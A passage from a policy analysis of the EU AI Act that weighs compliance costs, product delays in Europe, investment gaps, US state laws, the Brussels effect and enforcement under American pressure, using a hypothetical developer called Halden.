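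Every reporting deadline also starts only when the developer notices the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, exposed the agents on the German wiki, and Anthropic took about two months to deal with the false tip. Under the present rules, a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. Legislators could give developers a reason to monitor their agents by starting the deadline when a company with adequate monitoring would have noticed the incident.

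## What the rules cost, and whether they change conduct outside Europe

Audits, outside tests, documentation and monitoring AI agents well enough to notice an incident all cost money. Critics of binding rules say these costs delay useful products and push companies abroad. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wanted the EU to pause the AI Act until officials had assessed the risks further, according to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*.

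Supporters answer that the costs are small and that people outside Europe benefit too, because companies often apply European rules worldwide.

### Where the 17% figure comes from

The most quoted estimate is that the Act adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies calculated it for the European Commission in 2020. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, apparently applied the 17% to all European AI investment and concluded that the law would cost more than €30 billion by 2025.

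*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) objected that CEPS's 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only if the company did none of the required work already. CEPS assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk, which reduces €30 billion to €3 billion even before subtracting work that companies would do anyway. The true share may be higher. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, a study funded by the Bavarian government, puts it at about a quarter, which would make the total €7.5 billion.

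The American think tank also said a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system (written procedures for controlling a company's work) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Commission staff said counting this cost would be "misleading" because most AI companies already had such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). A medical device maker probably does have one, but a five-person company selling a CV-sorting tool is much less likely to. Both disputed figures still appear in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026).

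Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations for the more recent *European AI Standards* (2025). Some expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of managers' time. Legal technology companies reported €200,000 to €300,000 a year. Kilian runs an AI testing company, and most of these figures are forecasts by companies that would like lighter rules. Still, they are close to the CEPS figures, so a few hundred thousand euros is a reasonable guess for a company starting its compliance work from nothing.

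Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool spends €200,000 a year on compliance. That is 20% of its revenue if it sells €1 million worth of software a year, and 0.4% if it sells €50 million. The rules for high-risk systems could therefore unintentionally protect large vendors from small competitors. Simplified paperwork helps smaller companies, but they still have to test their products properly.

In its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the Commission projected savings of €297 million to €433 million. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the package's savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. An estimate of what vendors save on paperwork would indeed leave out the harm to an applicant whom a faulty tool rejects.

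Nobody can measure the cost yet, because the law's main duties start in December 2027. The Commission could ask a few hundred vendors to record their hours and spending on testing and documentation now, and again in 2028. Comparing the two records would show how much the law added.

### What a frontier safety process costs

Frontier developers can spread compliance costs over far more money. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compared the cost of following the European Parliament's draft rules with the investment needed to build a model:

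| Training operations | Investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest model, the researchers assumed five extra staff for three months on San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, and the cost of documentation and quality management. The Future Society, which campaigns for strict rules, counts the full price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for later models. This makes the shares look small. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) charged each model only for the part of the chips' useful life it used, and put GPT-4's chips and staff at tens of millions of dollars each. On that basis, €1 million would be closer to 1% than to 0.22%.

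Five people working for three months would also be far too few for a frontier model in 2026. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, employs 40 safety staff for a year at $500,000 each and pays outside evaluators $5 million, a total of $25 million. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of current frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If Halden-4 cost $500 million to train, the safety process would add 5% to that cost.

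In the earlier example, releasing the model a month late cost Halden $167 million in sales, nearly seven times as much as the safety process. But the Code of Practice doesn't make Halden wait for official approval, and outside evaluators can work while Halden runs its own tests. Halden loses the month only if its safeguards fail, and the rules are meant to delay the release in that case.

The 5% also leaves out the safeguards themselves. A law that required monitoring as extensive as OpenAI's would be expensive. But OpenAI introduced its monitoring voluntarily, so counting all of that expense as a cost of regulation would be wrong.

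Compliance may take up a larger share of a model's cost as training gets cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. If cheaper chips account for much of the saving, small companies will start to exceed the EU's compute threshold, and a $1 million safety process might add 20% to the cost of a $5 million model. This is a good reason to raise the threshold over time, but not to exempt the richest developers.

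### Products that reached Europe late

The best evidence on delays is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data-protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

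Most of these delays did not keep Europeans from using the best model available. The main exception was the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which arrived 71 days late while it was the highest-ranked model, though European developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the start. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies.

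Well-known cases show the same pattern, with different laws behind them:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Reached iPhones about five months after the US launch | Digital Markets Act (competition) |
| Meta's AI assistant, 2024 | Postponed until March 2025 | Data protection |
| OpenAI's advanced voice mode, 2024 | About a month late | AI Act |
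| Apple's Siri AI, 2026 | Missing from iPhones and iPads, but available on Macs | Digital Markets Act |

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) named the AI Act as the law cited when OpenAI withheld its voice mode from the EU. But OpenAI at first withheld it from Britain and Switzerland too, where the Act doesn't apply, so the Act can't be the whole explanation.

Companies and regulators also disagree about who is to blame. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give rival assistants the same access to the iPhone as its own. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that this would expose users' private data, and that the Commission rejected its plan to launch Siri AI while phasing in a safer form of access over 18 months. The Commission replied that Apple had simply asked for an exemption and that the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only" (MacRumors,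 *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's*, 2026). Apple has a real security concern, but it also gains if its assistant has no equal competitor on the iPhone. The dispute is about competition law and would exist without the AI Act.

BEUC, a European consumer group, and other campaigners argue that privacy and safety justify such delays, according to *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025). *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, wants policymakers to consider the risk of delay when they design AI rules. These positions are compatible, since a delay can be worthwhile and still have drawbacks.

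The App Association, an industry group that has received much of its funding from Apple, tried to put a price on delay. It surveyed more than 1,000 small technology companies and estimated that those in the EU and UK lose between $109,000 and $375,000 a year on average. Most of the higher figure comes from savings that a typical company supposedly misses when AI models arrive a year late:

$1.75 million in operating costs × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ $312,000

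The 0.85 is the share of companies that say AI saves them money. The other numbers are the share facing delays, the assumed share of savings that depends on the delayed models, and an allowance for workarounds. The calculation leaves out how much AI saves, which in the same survey was a median of 8.9% of costs. Including it reduces the loss to about $28,000. The survey also doesn't separate the effects of the AI Act from those of other laws. In the US, 44% of developers also reported delays due to regulation, compared with 58% in the EU and UK.

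The Act could still cause delays, because GovAI's data end before the Commission gained its power to fine model providers. The UK has similar data-protection law but no AI Act, so if delays rise in the EU from August 2026 but not in the UK, the Act is the likely cause. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model in the data reached the EU or the UK late. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be the greater barrier to European access, since export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model.

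### The investment gap is older than the Act

The US attracts far more AI investment than Europe. The gap was already very wide when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, though critics often blame the Act for it. That year, the European Investment Bank reported that the US and China together received more than 80% of the world's annual equity investment in AI and blockchain, while the EU received 7%.

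Britain never adopted the EU's AI Act, yet it also fell further behind the United States in private AI investment. According to Stanford University's AI Index, American investment was about 12 times Britain's in 2020 ($23.6 billion against $1.9 billion) and 24 times in 2024 ($109.1 billion against $4.5 billion).

Other explanations are more obvious. American start-ups can raise money from much larger venture capital funds, and American pension funds invest far more in them. Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a great deal for data centres. The EU has more people than the US, but a start-up that wants to sell to all of them must deal with 27 legal systems and many languages.

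In a survey described in ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, 24% of founders had moved their headquarters or were considering it because of regulation. The Commission's researchers found that 3.3% to 4.3% of start-ups with venture capital had moved, ten times the rate for comparable companies without it. Both groups face the same rules, so access to American investors probably explains much of the difference.

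The claim that lighter rules have drawn investment to Britain is also hard to support. American technology companies pledged £31 billion there in September 2025, and ministers presented the pledges as a success for their approach. But France, where the Act applies in full, had announced €109 billion in AI pledges seven months earlier. The pledges in both countries may not all be spent, and most of the money is for data centres, whose owners care more about power and land than about safety frameworks.

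A better test would follow similar start-ups in the EU and UK before and after December 2027, comparing those that sell high-risk systems with those that don't. The appliedAI Institute has so far found no difference in private funding between the Act's risk classes in Germany. That is mildly reassuring, though investors may not worry about rules that are still a year away.

### Is there a patchwork of 50 state laws?

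Only California, New York and Illinois have laws for frontier AI developers, and these laws have become more alike. For those developers, President Trump exaggerates when he argues that the US needs one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as Jung quotes him. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) showed that California and New York used the same compute threshold from the start, but New York originally defined large developers by spending on compute rather than by revenue. California's SB 53 also lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with other rules that the state has designated, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

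The claim is stronger for laws on how people use AI, which can bind small companies too. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* looks at a Californian rule on risk assessments. The state expected a company to need 120 hours in the first year. When AEI's analyst asked the chatbots Claude and Grok to play compliance officers, they projected 400 to 580 hours. Neither figure is very reliable, as the analyst acknowledges. But suppose a company really needed 580 hours at $150 an hour in each of 50 states, and could reuse nothing:

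50 × 580 × $150 = $4.35 million

Halden could easily afford this cost, but a start-up with ten employees could not. The actual cost would be far lower, because most states have no comparable rule and a company can reuse much of its work. Colorado's original AI law never took effect, partly because xAI sued, the Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026.

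The federal government has not supplied better evidence. The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws was due in March 2026, but Jung wrote in late June that it had not appeared. A list of conflicting requirements, with the hours companies spend on each, would support the case for preemption better than the number 50 does.

### How a European rule travels

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the *Brussels effect* in 2012. A company that can't afford to leave the European market will follow European rules everywhere if that costs less than making separate versions of its product, so the EU doesn't need to persuade any other government.

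Suppose Halden makes $15 billion of its $20 billion in annual sales outside the EU, and a separate EU version of its model would cost $30 million a year. Halden would then apply an EU rule worldwide if doing so cost less than $30 million a year, or 0.2% of its sales outside the EU. A test for dangerous capabilities would fall well below that limit, because Halden trains one model and needs to test it only once. A filter that annoys customers and loses 1% of sales would cost $150 million outside the EU, so Halden would use it only in the EU.

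The effect also fails when a company can switch off a feature by location. In January 2026, after the scandal over sexualised images, X said it would block Grok from generating images of real people in underwear in places where that was illegal. Apple also withheld Siri AI from European iPhones. A developer that publishes its model's weights and sells nothing in Europe has little to lose by ignoring EU rules. CEPS (2026) notes that European companies depend on open models, mostly American and Chinese, over which Europe has very little influence.

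The Act may affect smaller companies through their customers. IAPP's *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* warns vendors outside Europe not to put off gathering evidence just because the high-risk rules have been delayed. A European bank buying American credit software, for example, will want to see test results before it signs, whenever the rules take effect.

### One framework and one model?

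OpenAI's joint compliance framework for California and the EU and Google's single framework may not result from the Brussels effect, because California also required a framework and the companies had started writing them before either law existed. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* suggests that SB 53 could become an American version of the effect, as California's car emission standards did.

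Influence also ran from companies to Brussels. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares the third draft of the Code with the published practices of more than a dozen companies and collects passages relevant to its safety measures. Much of the Code therefore commits the companies that sign it to doing reliably what the best of them had already said they would do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code may indicate what the world will come to expect of frontier developers. If so, Europe will have spread American practices at least as much as its own ideas.

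Training-data summaries are clearer evidence of European influence, because few companies published anything similar before the Act. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found 39 summaries by August 2026. Anyone in the world can read them. Most providers say they used Common Crawl, a huge and regularly updated copy of the web, but don't say which version.

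Companies also mostly release the same models in Europe and America. Of the releases GovAI examined, 89% reached the EU on time. But companies can put different filters around the same model in different countries, and release dates don't show whether they do.

### Has American pressure softened enforcement?

The Trump administration has put heavy pressure on the EU over its digital rules. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, and the US barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

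The Commission continued anyway, sending its first formal requests under the AI Act the following month. It may soon open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. It has also proposed 38 more staff for the AI Office, although the 2027 EU budget still has to fund them. Such cases normally take more than a year, so the absence of a fine after four months doesn't show weakness.

The Omnibus is harder to judge because American officials wanted looser rules, but so did many European companies, and the technical standards were in fact late. Pressure could also quietly keep officials from opening cases. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The Commission could make the effect of pressure easier to judge by publishing when and why it opens and closes each inquiry. Comparing its treatment of American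 and European developers would also help, though Mistral is almost the only European company at this level.

American influence is easier to see in Britain, where the government reportedly delayed its AI bill to avoid diverging from Washington. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update!* (2026) predicts that this "Washington effect" will last.

### What people outside the EU get for free

If the Commission makes Halden fix a weakness in its model, Halden will probably fix it for customers in Leeds and Chicago as well, because maintaining a separate, less safe version would be extra work. Those customers pay nothing towards the AI Office and don't have to wait if Europe gets the model late. A hospital in Chicago is also safer if criminals in Europe can't use the model to attack it.

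Some benefits of the European rules don't extend beyond the EU. Halden sends its model reports to the AI Office, which doesn't have to share them with British or American officials. If the Commission orders Halden to withdraw the model, the order covers only the European market. A company that adds a safeguard because of European law can remove it elsewhere at any time.

European officials evidently don't think the Brussels effect is enough. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, they are again pressing for a global AI agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hope that Trump's losses in the midterms will make an agreement more likely.

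An experiment could test whether European safety rules change how AI models behave elsewhere. Evaluators in Paris, London and New York could send the same 1,000 dangerous requests to the same model on the same day, and repeat the test after the Commission orders its developer to improve the safeguards. If Halden's model blocked 98% of requests in Paris and 88% in New York, Americans would know that the European rule they had been relying on didn't protect them. AISI and CAISI could run the test on products already on sale, without special access from developers.
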